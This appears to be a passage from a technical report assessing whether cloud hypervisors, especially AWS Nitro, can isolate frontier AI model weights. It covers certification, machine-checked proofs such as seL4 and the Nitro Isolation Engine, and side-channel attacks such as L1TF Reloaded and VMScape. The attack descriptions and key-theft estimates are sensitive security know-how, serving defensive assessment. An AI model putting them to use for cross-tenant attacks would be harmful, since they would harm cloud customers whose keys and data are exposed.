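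Some hypervisors outside military and aircraft systems have also been certified. IBM has repeatedly obtained certificates at EAL5 with additions for PR/SM, the firmware that divides its mainframes into partitions. In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM, a small hypervisor that protects virtual machines on Android phones from the main operating system, had reached level 5 of SESIP, a scheme originally designed for connected devices. Level 5 is the scheme's highest and includes testing against highly capable attackers. Both pKVM and the Nitro Hypervisor are derived from KVM, so pKVM's certification shows that a KVM-based design can pass a demanding evaluation if the trusted part is small enough.

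Mainstream server hypervisors are usually evaluated differently. NIAP has evaluated versions of VMware's ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V against a protection profile for virtualisation, which requires specific functions and tests rather than a high EAL. A certificate for Hyper-V on Windows Server would also be weak evidence about Azure's security, because Azure's hosts run their own edition of Windows and many have Boost hardware.

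### Nitro against the profile's demands

The withdrawn US profile is still a useful checklist. No lab has checked Nitro against it, so "met" in the table means that AWS describes a feature that would satisfy the requirement.

| Demand | Nitro | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start only from verified code, and stop if a check fails | Met | The Controller checks firmware before the Security Chip releases the processors. A server that fails goes out of service |
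| Guarantee each partition its memory and processor time | Met on most instance types | Fixed-performance instances keep their own cores and memory. Burstable ones do not |
| Block all flows that the configuration does not allow | Partly met | AWS keeps instances apart and attaches devices only on authorised commands, but publishes no complete flow policy |
| Limit changes to the configuration while running | Partly met | The Controller checks each command. AWS does not describe what limits the hypervisor itself enforces |
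| Apply least privilege inside the trusted software | Partly met | AWS divides work between the cards and the hypervisor, but does not describe divisions inside the hypervisor |
| Keep the code simple enough to analyse fully | Not disclosed | AWS removed many functions but gives no line count |
| Model the policy formally and connect it to the specification | Partly met on Graviton5, not disclosed elsewhere | AWS has proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which only its Graviton5 servers use |
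| Find covert channels and estimate their capacity | Partly met | AWS lists which caches instances share, but publishes no capacities |
| Undergo independent penetration testing by the government | Not disclosed | NCC Group ran no hands-on tests |
| Evaluate the hardware and firmware with the kernel | Not disclosed | NCC Group left out the cards and their firmware |
| Let the customer confirm that the installed copy matches the developer's master copy | Not met | Nitro servers check signatures, but attestation does not identify the hypervisor to a customer |

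Nitro meets design requirements best and evidence requirements worst. AWS could fill several of the gaps without changing the servers, by publishing an information flow policy and the size of the hypervisor, or by letting an independent lab attack a production machine. AWS may already have some of this evidence but not have published it. An independent lab would also have to examine the Nitro Cards.

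The last row would require a technical change. A customer would need a signed measurement of the hypervisor and the card firmware, and a way to recognise approved versions. Google's ledger for Private AI Compute is a partial example of the second.

The table covers only the processor, the hypervisor and the cards, so a server that met every requirement would still need a separate evaluation of its accelerators and the connections between them.

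### Certificates and continual patching

Cloud providers can reasonably reply that a certificate applies to one version of a product, but a cloud host changes whenever the provider installs a patch. If certification delayed an urgent fix, it could make customers less safe.

Two makers of separation kernels had a similar argument in Aviation Today. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO said that, to his company's knowledge, nobody had maintained the certificates issued under the US profile since 2011, so any flaws found later remained in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills conceded that this was technically correct for the certified version but called it irrelevant. He said Green Hills used the certified code as a base and gave customers updated versions with equally detailed security evidence. He added that public databases listed no vulnerabilities in INTEGRITY-178.

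Jastroch's argument is stronger as a criticism of old certificates than of the kernel itself. Jaenicke's reply is reasonable for a customer who can inspect the new evidence, but outsiders have only the vendor's word that the new evidence is as good as the original. The absence of listed vulnerabilities could mean that the code is very good or that few outsiders have examined it. Their companies compete, so both men had an interest in the dispute.

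The US profile anticipated updates by requiring procedures for fixing flaws and a plan for maintaining the kernel's rating. sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* shows that in July 2009, ten months after the first certificate, Green Hills extended it to cover a processor card for the Joint Strike Fighter. Ten months may be fast enough for a new aircraft part, but it would be far too slow for fixing a flaw that lets one cloud customer read another's memory.

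Newer schemes expect more upkeep. BSI limits certificates to five years and recommends reassessing a product regularly, for example every year, if users need current results. The vendor has to report newly discovered vulnerabilities immediately. For the United States, atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* describes a search for known flaws no more than 30 days before NIAP lists a product (atsec's German lab evaluated PikeOS and L4Re). If the vendor can't fix a serious flaw in time, the lab must submit a plan with a deadline. According to *Security Certification*, SYSGO offers quarterly security bulletins, but three months is a long time to wait for news of an actively exploited flaw.

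A provider could reduce the conflict between certification and patching by certifying only a small component that rarely changes. The L4Re evaluation supports this approach, because the lab reused results from a 2025 certification when it examined the 2026 version. If the certified component alone controlled the stage-2 tables, AWS could patch most of the hypervisor without reopening the evaluation. The lab would still have to confirm that the changing software could not bypass the component, and an urgent flaw in the component would still need an immediate patch. Until the patched version was certified, customers would be better off running it than the certified version with the flaw.

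### How governments approve clouds for secret data

Governments already keep classified information in commercial clouds. They approve a whole service, including its buildings, networks and staff, and rely heavily on physical separation, so their approval does not necessarily mean that they consider cloud hypervisors strong enough for frontier weights.

The US Defense Department sorts cloud services into Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. For Level 5, the department's cloud security guide has required providers to physically separate federal customers from the public, but has accepted virtual separation between federal customers. Level 6 services need cleared staff, infrastructure dedicated to classified work, and a connection to the department's Secret network.

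AWS follows this pattern. It opened its first region for Top Secret data in 2014 and a separate one for Secret data in 2017, both disconnected from the public internet. A foreign intelligence service cannot simply open an account in one of these regions and start a virtual machine on the same server as its target. The hypervisor still matters, because different agencies and programmes may share servers within a region.

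Approval therefore relies on physical separation to keep the public out and on the hypervisor to keep approved customers apart. This is some evidence that officials accept virtual separation between vetted customers, but much weaker evidence that they would trust the same hypervisor between a Secret programme and an anonymous member of the public. A lab that rents whole servers gets part of the same benefit, but it must also pay for cleared staff and an isolated network if it wants them.

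Some military systems rely on separation inside a single machine. According to Aviation Today, Collins Aerospace chose a later version of INTEGRITY-178 in 2020 for a US Navy combat-training system that can handle four encrypted channels at once, ranging from unclassified to Top Secret. Such a system can combine classification levels that AWS keeps in different regions, but its designers control all the software and specify in advance which information flows are allowed.

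## Machine-checked proofs of isolation

Even the US separation-kernel profile did not require a mathematical proof that a kernel's source code enforces its security policy. Researchers and companies have since produced such proofs. The proofs most relevant to cloud hosting cover seL4, a microkernel that can also act as a hypervisor; SeKVM, a research version of KVM; and the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that AWS runs on its newest Arm servers. All of these proofs concern ordinary processors, not accelerators.

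Their developers used proof assistants, programs that help people write proofs and check every step against the rules of logic. A proof covers every input and every state in a mathematical model of the system, so it can rule out mistakes that tests of particular inputs would miss, but only if the model matches the real machine and the proved property is the one users need.

### seL4, the reference case

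The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* dates the completion of the first machine-checked proof of a kernel's code to 29 July 2009. The developers had written a specification of seL4 in higher-order logic, a mathematical language that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can check. They then proved that the C code refines the specification, which means that the code can do only what the specification allows. If B(x) is the set of behaviours that x can produce, the theorem is:

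B(code) ⊆ B(specification)

The specification allows no buffer overruns or jumps to an attacker's code, so neither can happen in the kernel as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, reports in *seL4* that the kernel's proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. The proof has 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. This is a strong reason to verify a small kernel rather than a whole hypervisor.

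Code can correctly implement a bad specification, so the developers also proved that the specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability in a correctly configured system. The code enforces these properties too because it refines the specification.

A faulty or malicious compiler could still turn correct source code into an insecure program. In *The seL4 Microkernel*, Heiser (2024) describes automatic tools that address this by translating both the C code and the compiled program into a common form, then proving that the two are equivalent. To keep the proofs up to date, the developers reject any change to the main version of the kernel that breaks a proof, unless someone also repairs the proof.

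How much of this applies depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later news from the Foundation.

| Processor | Can the verified version run virtual machines? | Proved properties |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Correct code, integrity, confidentiality and a correct compiled program |
| 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode | Yes | Correct code |
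| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Correct code, integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Correct code, integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Correct code, except for an optimised route for common messages |

The 64-bit Arm version of seL4 is the closest to what a cloud needs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, completed that version's confidentiality proof in the second half of 2026. However, the verified configuration is for the Tegra X2, an embedded processor. On x86, which Intel and AMD servers use, the proofs cover neither virtual machines nor the security properties.

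All the verified versions also run on a single processor core. Researchers are working on proofs for a "multikernel", a system with a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Neutrality, the company behind the x86 hypervisor analysis, is extending seL4's proofs and hardware support to build a cloud platform called Atoll. Most current uses of seL4 are in embedded systems such as drones and electric cars.

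### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, work correctly.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and bring it into a valid initial state.
- **Hardware.** The processor behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. The kernel also manages the processor's caches correctly.
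- **DMA.** Devices that use it are absent or do not misbehave. None of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU that would enforce this.
- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not information that leaks through timing.

The DMA assumption is a serious limitation for an AI server, which depends on fast network cards and accelerators that constantly use DMA.

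The seL4 proofs assume that cache maintenance and the saving and restoring of registers work correctly. In July 2026, developers fixed two bugs that violated these assumptions in verified versions of the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with enough access rights could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. This bug was present in every earlier release. The other bug could let one thread overwrite a processor register that another was using.

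The same release fixed a worse bug on x86. A malicious guest could cooperate with a malicious copy of its device-emulation software to run code with the kernel's full privileges. The bug affected only an unverified configuration. A lab considering a product built on seL4 would therefore need to know whether the product's exact configuration is verified.

These bugs are not evidence against the proofs. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. The published assumptions give reviewers a short list of places to look for bugs.

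### SeKVM

seL4's developers designed a new kernel, but Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, started from KVM and split it in two. A small trusted core, KCore, controls guests' memory and saved registers, while a much larger part called KServ, which includes the Linux kernel, loses direct access to both. To give a guest more memory, KServ proposes a free page. KCore checks that no other guest's device can reach the page, maps it into the guest's stage-2 tables and removes it from KServ's own. When the guest stops, KCore wipes the page before KServ can use it again. The trusted part has only a few thousand lines of code, and Li and colleagues measured a "modest" slowdown on real applications compared with ordinary KVM. They proved the core correct on Arm processors with several cores, and their model includes caches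 and shared page tables. Like seL4's developers, they assumed correct hardware and excluded side channels, and they also trusted the compiler. SeKVM is a research prototype, but it shows that developers can retrofit a verified core to a full-featured hypervisor without giving up most of its speed.

### How the Nitro Hypervisor lost its privileges

AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026. Mulligan's announcement to researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), lists seL4 and SeKVM among the engine's inspirations. The engine is always on in AWS's M9g and M9gd instances, which use the 192-core Graviton5 processor. Amazon Science presents the engine as a separation kernel in Rushby's sense.

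On Graviton5, the engine runs beneath the hypervisor and controls the stage-2 tables, which the hypervisor controls directly on earlier Nitro servers. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which guests to create, what resources they get, when they run and when to move them, but it cannot read or change a guest's memory or registers. For any operation that touches a guest's state, it must make a hypercall, a request to more privileged software. The engine checks each request before acting on it.

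Guests can also make requests. A guest with several virtual processors can use a call named PSCI_CPU_ON to start one of them. Amazon Science describes what happens if a virtual processor mistakenly tries to start itself:

1. **Request.** The virtual processor makes the call and gives itself as the target. Control passes to the engine.
2. **Check.** After several other error checks, the engine finds that the target is the caller. A processor that was off could not have made the call, so the target must already be on.
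3. **Effect.** The engine returns the error code AlreadyOn and leaves everything else in the system unchanged.

The requirement to leave everything else unchanged is important for security because a faulty handler could return the right error code while also overwriting another guest's registers. A test that checked only the error code would miss this, but AWS's specification rules it out.

On an older server, an attacker who escapes from a guest into the Nitro Hypervisor could change the stage-2 tables and read a neighbouring lab's weights from memory. On Graviton5, they would also need a flaw in the engine or a harmful request that it wrongly accepts. They could still stop a guest from running, because the hypervisor controls scheduling.

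The engine also makes an attack by AWS staff harder, because a malicious change to the hypervisor would no longer be enough to copy a guest's memory. An insider would have to change the engine or other trusted parts, such as the Nitro Cards. AWS as a company still controls updates to all of these.

### Contracts for Rust code

AWS wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), its restricted subset of Rust. The subset leaves out advanced features such as dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses which function to call while it is running. These features make a program's behaviour harder to describe mathematically. AWS defined the meaning of μRust in higher-order logic so that programs written in it can be verified in Isabelle/HOL. *AutoCorrode software verification framework for Isabelle/HOL* (Mulder, Mulligan and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools, which are public as AutoCorrode.

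For each piece of code c, AWS wrote a contract with a precondition P, which describes the state before c runs, and a postcondition Q, which describes the state afterwards. A common notation for this is {P} c {Q}. AWS proved "total correctness", which means that whenever P holds, c finishes without a runtime error and Q then holds. A weaker kind of proof would allow c to run forever. Total correctness also rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows.

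To prove a contract, AWS works backwards from Q to find the weakest precondition, wp(c, Q), which is the least restrictive condition that guarantees success. It then has to prove that:

P ⇒ wp(c, Q)

For example, suppose c adds two numbers x and y and stores the result in eight bits, which can hold values up to 255. The addition succeeds only if x + y ≤ 255. If P guarantees that both numbers are at most 100, their sum is at most 200 and the proof succeeds. If P allows x to be 200 and y to be 100, the proof fails because the sum could be 300, a problem that tests with only small numbers would miss.

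AWS writes the contracts in separation logic, which is designed for programs that manipulate memory directly. Its central symbol, ∗, joins statements about separate pieces of memory. If P describes one guest's record and R describes memory that the code does not touch, a proof about P extends automatically:

If {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}

R is still true after c has run. Without this rule, AWS would have to prove for every operation that each unrelated record in memory stays the same.

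### Noninterference

Code that has been proved to follow its specification can still leak a secret if the specification allows it. AWS therefore also proved a form of noninterference, the property that an observer learns nothing about private data from any step the system takes.

Write s ~ t if an observer cannot tell state s from state t, because the two differ only in data hidden from that observer. Let step(s, a) be the state that results when the system performs action a in state s. Noninterference requires, for all states s and t and every action a:

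s ~ t ⇒ step(s, a) ~ step(t, a)

An observer who cannot distinguish two states before an action also cannot distinguish the states that result from it. Applying this rule repeatedly extends it to any sequence of actions.

Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two machines, A and B. Each has a public register, which the observer can see, and a private register, which the observer cannot. Suppose both machines run the instruction "if the private register contains 1, set the public register to 1":

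| Machine | Public, before | Private, before | Public, after | Private, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the instruction, both public registers contain 0, so the observer cannot tell A from B. Afterwards, the public registers differ, and the observer can work out both private values. The program's choice of branch revealed the private value, even though the program never copied the private register into the public one. A check for direct copies alone would miss this leak.

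Rushby's conditions from 1981 lead to the same property. Suppose red cannot distinguish states x and y, so that RED(x) = RED(y). His first condition then gives:

RED(COP(x)) = REDOP(RED(x)) = REDOP(RED(y)) = RED(COP(y))

Red therefore cannot distinguish the results either. His second condition, that black sees no change while red is running, closely resembles the integrity property AWS proved, that an operation on one virtual machine does not affect the private state of another.

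Strict noninterference would make a virtual machine useless, since no information could leave it. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in an abstract for a 2026 conference on theorem proving, explain that their confidentiality property therefore permits certain "declassification" flows. For instance, the hypervisor may need the address a guest tried to use before it can supply the missing memory. If these exceptions were too broad, the engine could leak something important without violating the theorem.

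The definition also covers only what the model includes. Suppose both branches of a program set the public register to 1, but one takes longer. The registers match afterwards, so the program passes the test above, but an observer who times the program could still learn the private value. The seL4 Foundation considers this a standard limitation of information-flow proofs.

AWS proves noninterference on a high-level specification in which each hypercall is a single step. It then uses refinement, as seL4's developers did, to connect that specification to the contracts for the code.

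### How much of the engine AWS has verified

Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and stated that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations". By mid-2026 the figure had reached 330,000 lines, but AWS described the coverage more narrowly. Chong and colleagues list:

- the core calls for managing virtual machines
- guest power management, which includes calls such as PSCI_CPU_ON
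- various utility calls
- part of the handling of aborts, which are the faults that occur when a processor cannot complete an instruction or a memory access

They had yet to verify the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to guests. Mulligan's phrase "all operations" was too broad in December, unless AWS narrowed its proofs while adding 70,000 lines to them. Mulligan may have meant all the operations in the specification at the time, but most readers would have taken the phrase to mean all the engine's operations.

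Saidi's June 2026 post is also inconsistent. He writes that isolation holds across all possible system behaviours, but later limits the guarantee to sequences of events that the verification covers. Only the narrower statement is accurate. AWS's phrase "formally verified hypervisor" is misleading because the proofs cover part of the engine but not the much larger Nitro Hypervisor above it.

A mistake in the unverified parts could break isolation even if every verified call worked correctly. For example, if the code that manages devices gave a network card access to the wrong memory, the card could read another guest's data. An accelerator would depend on the same kind of code because it also attaches as a PCI device.

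Still, the verified part includes creating guests, mapping memory and reclaiming it, the operations in which a hypervisor could most easily give one customer's page to another. A proof that these operations work for every input is much stronger evidence than NCC Group's design review.

Many processor cores can enter the engine at once, a problem that seL4's single-core proofs avoid. AWS used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the engine's locks and other coordination mechanisms work correctly. Amazon Science has promised a later article on how the team reasons about concurrent code.

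### What AWS assumes and what outsiders can check

Saidi says the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, and refers readers to a white paper for the details. Relying on the compiler gives weaker protection than seL4 has on some processors, where tools check the compiled program. If an attacker altered AWS's compiler or build system, the proofs about the source code would still be valid, but the servers would run a program that doesn't match that code.

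The proofs are a real obstacle for a corrupt developer. A disguised bug in a verified function should make its proof fail, so the developer would have to hide the change in unverified code or weaken the specification without a reviewer noticing. This protection works only if AWS reruns the proofs before every release. AWS says it will maintain the proofs as it adds features.

AWS's earlier proofs about the Nitro Controller are separate, and nothing in its announcements suggests that it has combined them with the proofs about the engine into a single theorem about the whole server. AWS also does not mention timing channels in the announcements, and its main protection against them is still its policy on sharing cores and caches.

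As of December 2026, AWS does not seem to have carried out its plan to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Outsiders have had only partial access, which is not enough to check the complete proof. The AutoCorrode tools are public, and PLDI, an academic conference on programming languages, hosted a tutorial. According to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), participants worked on proofs using examples from the project. Wilson's slides also describe the white paper as open for public review.

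If AWS released the files, checking the logic would be easy, since Amazon Science reports that Isabelle/HOL could run the quarter-million-line version of the proof in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers would need much longer to decide whether the specifications describe the right behaviour, whether the list of permitted flows is too broad, and whether the model matches a real Graviton5 processor. AWS tests the model against the processor by generating runnable code from its specifications. A customer would also need proof that a particular server runs the verified version, which Nitro's attestation does not provide.

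### seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine compared

| | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Embedded systems | Cloud servers with Graviton5 processors |
| Language | C, with some assembly | Restricted Rust |
| Size of proofs | 200,000 lines in 2009, now over a million | About 330,000 lines |
| Coverage | The kernel's C code after start-up, in specific configurations | Core calls for managing guests, and part of abort handling |
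| Integrity and confidentiality | Proved on 64-bit Arm and some other processors | Proved for the operations covered, with permitted flows |
| Availability | Proved for the kernel's specification | Not among the properties that AWS lists |
| Several cores | Not covered | Runs on 192 cores, with separate proofs for its locks |
| Compiler | Checked on some processors | Assumed correct |
| DMA devices | Assumed absent or harmless | PCI device management not yet covered |
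| Public access | All code and proofs | Proof tools and selected examples |

seL4 has the better evidence, because its proofs cover more of the kernel and anyone can inspect them. The engine is more relevant to a cloud customer, because AWS designed it for large servers and already uses it there. AWS calls its proof comparable in scale to seL4's, which is true of the 2009 proof but not of the current one. Line counts also don't show which theorem is stronger, since one project may simply write longer proofs than another.

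Both leave a gap around devices that use DMA. For CPU-only servers, AWS could close much of the gap by verifying the remaining device code and letting outsiders inspect the result.

### Whether AI could extend the proofs

Labour has been the main obstacle to wider verification, and AI may reduce it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false. For comparison, Anthropic says verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. Heiser's figure of 11 is probably lower because it excludes the reusable tools.

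A buyer doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof. Proof assistants typically allow only a small part of their code to create theorems, so they reject an invalid step whether a person or a model wrote it. AWS could therefore use AI to write proofs for the engine's unverified device and interrupt code without lowering its standard of proof. AI could also repair proofs after each update, which would reduce the conflict between strong assurance and fast patching that affects certified kernels.

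However, many of the new proofs establish much less than isolation between virtual machines. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful, but a hypervisor must also keep secrets, and it must do both on many cores for requests of any number and order.

Cheaper proofs may also extend coverage less than expected. If Heiser's square rule holds, cutting the cost of verification to a tenth would let a team verify a specification only about three times as large for the same money, and cutting it to a hundredth would allow one ten times as large. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to proofs that AI writes, and a design with independent modules could do better. But the rule is a reason to keep the trusted component small even if proofs become cheaper.

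The harder problem is deciding what to prove. An AI system could write a specification that leaves out an important requirement, then produce a valid proof that the code satisfies that specification. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, the most dangerous error might be a missing limit on what a device can read, or an unnecessary entry in the list of permitted flows. People who understand the hardware and the threat would still have to review the specification.

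AI could also help examine the assumptions that proofs do not check. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues fixed in seL4 17.0.0, which focused on unverified configurations and code outside the proofs. Anthropic may have used its models to find them, although the Foundation does not say so. A similar audit of the Nitro Cards and the engine's device code could begin long before AWS has a proof for either.

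## Attacks and bug records from working systems

The seL4 and SeKVM proofs do not cover side channels, and AWS does not mention side channels in its announcements about the Nitro Isolation Engine. In 2025, researchers used a side channel to attack servers in AWS's and Google's commercial clouds. On Google's servers, they read a private key from another virtual machine. On AWS's servers, they read some of the hypervisor's data but nothing from other virtual machines' memory.

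These attacks and the public bug records for hypervisors concern ordinary processors, not accelerators.

### L1TF Reloaded

VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, developed the attack, called L1TF Reloaded. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues report in *Rain* that they rented a whole C5 server from AWS and whole N1 servers from Google, all with older Intel processors. They owned every virtual machine on these servers, so they put no customer's data at risk. Both companies gave permission but no inside information. The companies also confirmed that servers rented to one customer run the same hardware and software as shared ones, so the results apply to shared servers too.

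The attack combined two weaknesses the industry had known about since 2018. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in its caches, which a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in older Intel processors, lets a guest use these traces to read data from its core's Level 1 cache, bypassing stage-2 translation.

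Software can fully prevent this on the affected processors only by turning off hardware support for stage-2 translation, which makes virtual machines much slower. AWS and Google instead clear the Level 1 cache at certain points before a guest runs, and never let two customers use the same core at once. However, the hypervisor still runs on the guest's core. A core usually has two threads that share this cache, so the guest can run on one while the hypervisor handles a request on the other.

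The hypervisor normally puts little of value in that cache. But some ordinary code, which researchers call a "half-Spectre gadget", can make the processor load data from the wrong part of memory during speculative execution. Hertogh and colleagues found such code in the public version of KVM. They correctly guessed that both clouds' hypervisors, which are based on KVM, also contained it.

| Result | Google Cloud N1 | AWS C5 |
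|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers read the hypervisor's data? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they discover other virtual machines on the server? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they read those machines' memory? | Yes, including a web server's private key | No |
| How fast could they read? | About 1 byte per second | About 1 byte per second |
| How many bytes were correct at that speed? | About 50% | About 95% |
| Did the provider's monitoring detect the attack? | No | No |

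On Google's servers, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, in an average of 14.2 hours. The first stage could take from half an hour to three days. The researchers then added virtual machines to keep the server's memory, disks and network busy, and all ten further attempts succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours. A defence that Google has not made public made the attack less accurate on its servers but did not stop it.

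At 1 byte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 30,000 years, so the attack, like other slow channels, mainly threatens keys. Once the researchers had located the web server's key, reading it took about 24 minutes on average. An attacker who stole the key to an encrypted weights file this way would still need a copy of the file, but could get one from a storage system or a backup.

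Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*, it paid the researchers $151,515, the largest reward its cloud bug programme had given. Google also introduced "address space isolation" on the affected servers, so that KVM normally runs without access to sensitive data and switches to a fuller memory map only when it needs one.

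AWS said its customers had nothing to fix. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the attack does not put guest data on Nitro at risk. CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* reports that Amazon sponsored part of the research, which is some reason to be cautious about a result that favours AWS. However, the researchers published their code, and both companies used it to reproduce the attack.

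Both providers also installed the researchers' patch for the code in KVM. Patching each example separately is an unreliable defence, because the pattern is little more than a bounds check on an array index followed by a read from the array. Google had tried to remove all such code from KVM in 2020, but the researchers still found some.

### Why the attack did not reach guest data on AWS

Most hypervisors can read their guests' memory freely, but guests cannot read the host's. *Breaking Isolation* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic asymmetry in modern virtualisation. A processor that mispredicts while running standard KVM can therefore load data belonging to any guest.

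The Nitro Hypervisor leaves guests' memory out of its own memory map, so the processor has no address from which to load it. According to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025), AWS credits this design, as well as its patches, with protecting guest data. AWS had described the design before the researchers announced their attack. The result is unusually good evidence for Nitro because outsiders attacked a production server and the protection worked as AWS had claimed.

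Hertogh and colleagues used their attack to check the protection directly. The hypervisor's main map of physical memory did not include guests' memory, and guests' saved registers were not where KVM usually keeps them.

Still, AWS's statement that Nitro is naturally immune to L1TF is too strong, because the researchers used that flaw to read the hypervisor's memory. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) also describes a gap in the protection. KVM keeps a record describing each virtual machine. The researchers could not find another machine's record in the main map, but eventually read it through a different part of the hypervisor's memory. The record did not contain the machine's own data, but an attacker could use the host information in it to exploit another bug.

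The researchers did not establish whether guest data remained elsewhere, such as in the temporary buffers a hypervisor uses for input and output. AWS did not tell them exactly which memory it leaves out of the map, and they urged the company to publish those details "as their security hinges on such details".

The comparison also suggests that a hypervisor's size is a poor guide to how well it resists this kind of attack. AWS had removed the shell, the network code and most of the drivers, but the vulnerable code was in the part of KVM that remained. The difference between the two clouds was how much memory that code could reach. Both providers kept customers on separate cores, but this was not enough, because on Google's servers the hypervisor could bring the victim's data to the attacker's core.

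A proof of correctness would not necessarily have prevented the attack either, because the vulnerable code always gives the right answer and can therefore satisfy a specification that describes only results. A verified separation kernel that mapped every partition's memory could have the same weakness on an affected processor. On Graviton5, the Isolation Engine stops the Nitro Hypervisor from reading guests' memory, but the engine itself must sometimes handle guest state. An assessor should therefore check how much guest memory the engine maps.

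L1TF affects only older Intel processors. Hertogh and colleagues found that four of AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose instance types, and four of Google's 20 Intel-based types, may use them. A lab can avoid those types, or rent whole servers so that no other customer can run the attack on the same machine. But researchers have found similar flaws in newer processors, including one in AMD chips in 2025. A patch usually addresses only one flaw, while a defence that keeps data out of reach could also work against undiscovered ones.

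### VMScape

A second attack from 2025, VMScape, exploited the device emulator instead of the core of KVM. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that all AMD Zen processors and some Intel ones do not fully separate a guest's branch predictions (the processor's guesses about which way a program will go next) from the host's. A malicious guest can influence the host's predictions to make QEMU, KVM's usual device emulator, leak its own data.

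The VMScape attack leaked 32 bytes per second from an unmodified copy of QEMU on an AMD Zen 4 processor, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack found and extracted a secret within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). At 32 bytes per second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 1,000 years.

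According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page, the kernel's fix is to clear the stored predictions after running a potentially malicious guest, before returning control to a program such as QEMU. Linux already had a defence against similar attacks between ordinary programs, but it acted only when the processor switched from one program to another. QEMU can run straight after its guest without such a switch.

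VMScape does not work on Xen. Solar Designer (2025), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes Olivier Lambert's explanation. Guests' requests reach Dom0 indirectly, so Dom0 is much less likely to handle a request on the core the guest was using. Dom0 also lacks the unrestricted access to memory that Linux has in a KVM system.

Nitro avoids the published attack more directly, because its hypervisor does not include QEMU. The keys for encrypted volumes, the kind of secret VMScape can steal from QEMU, are on the Nitro Cards. This is an advantage of moving devices off the main processor, although ETH Zurich's exploit did not target a Nitro server. Google replaced QEMU with its own emulator, which may also run as an ordinary program on the main processor. The emulator's exposure to VMScape would have depended on details that Google has not published.

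### Where hypervisors have had flaws

Records of past flaws give a rough idea of how much Nitro gains by leaving out device emulation, but the estimate depends heavily on the hypervisor and on which components each record covers.

QEMU's flaws are the most clearly documented. Pan and colleagues classified 134 QEMU flaws published between 2019 and 2024. Fifty could corrupt the host program's memory, which may allow an attacker to escape from a guest. Most of the others caused crashes or leaked information. Because the Nitro Hypervisor does not include QEMU, none of the 134 should apply to it directly.

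Device emulation was also the root cause of VENOM, according to the Xen Project's *Hardening Hypervisors Against VENOM-Style Attacks*. Google's cloud avoided this QEMU flaw, but Xen systems could be vulnerable because Xen can use QEMU to provide virtual devices.

VMware's products have a similar history. Insinuator's *Analysis of Hypervisor Breakouts* (2013) lists flaws from 2012 in VMware's virtual floppy drive, its handling of virtual disks, and a channel between the guest's tools and the host. Across VMware, KVM and Xen, it found many flaws in features other than basic scheduling and isolation. In March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, patched three flaws in the ESXi hypervisor that attackers were already exploiting. Two were in features for communication and file sharing between a guest and its host. The third could let an attacker who controlled the program serving one guest break into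 ESXi's kernel.

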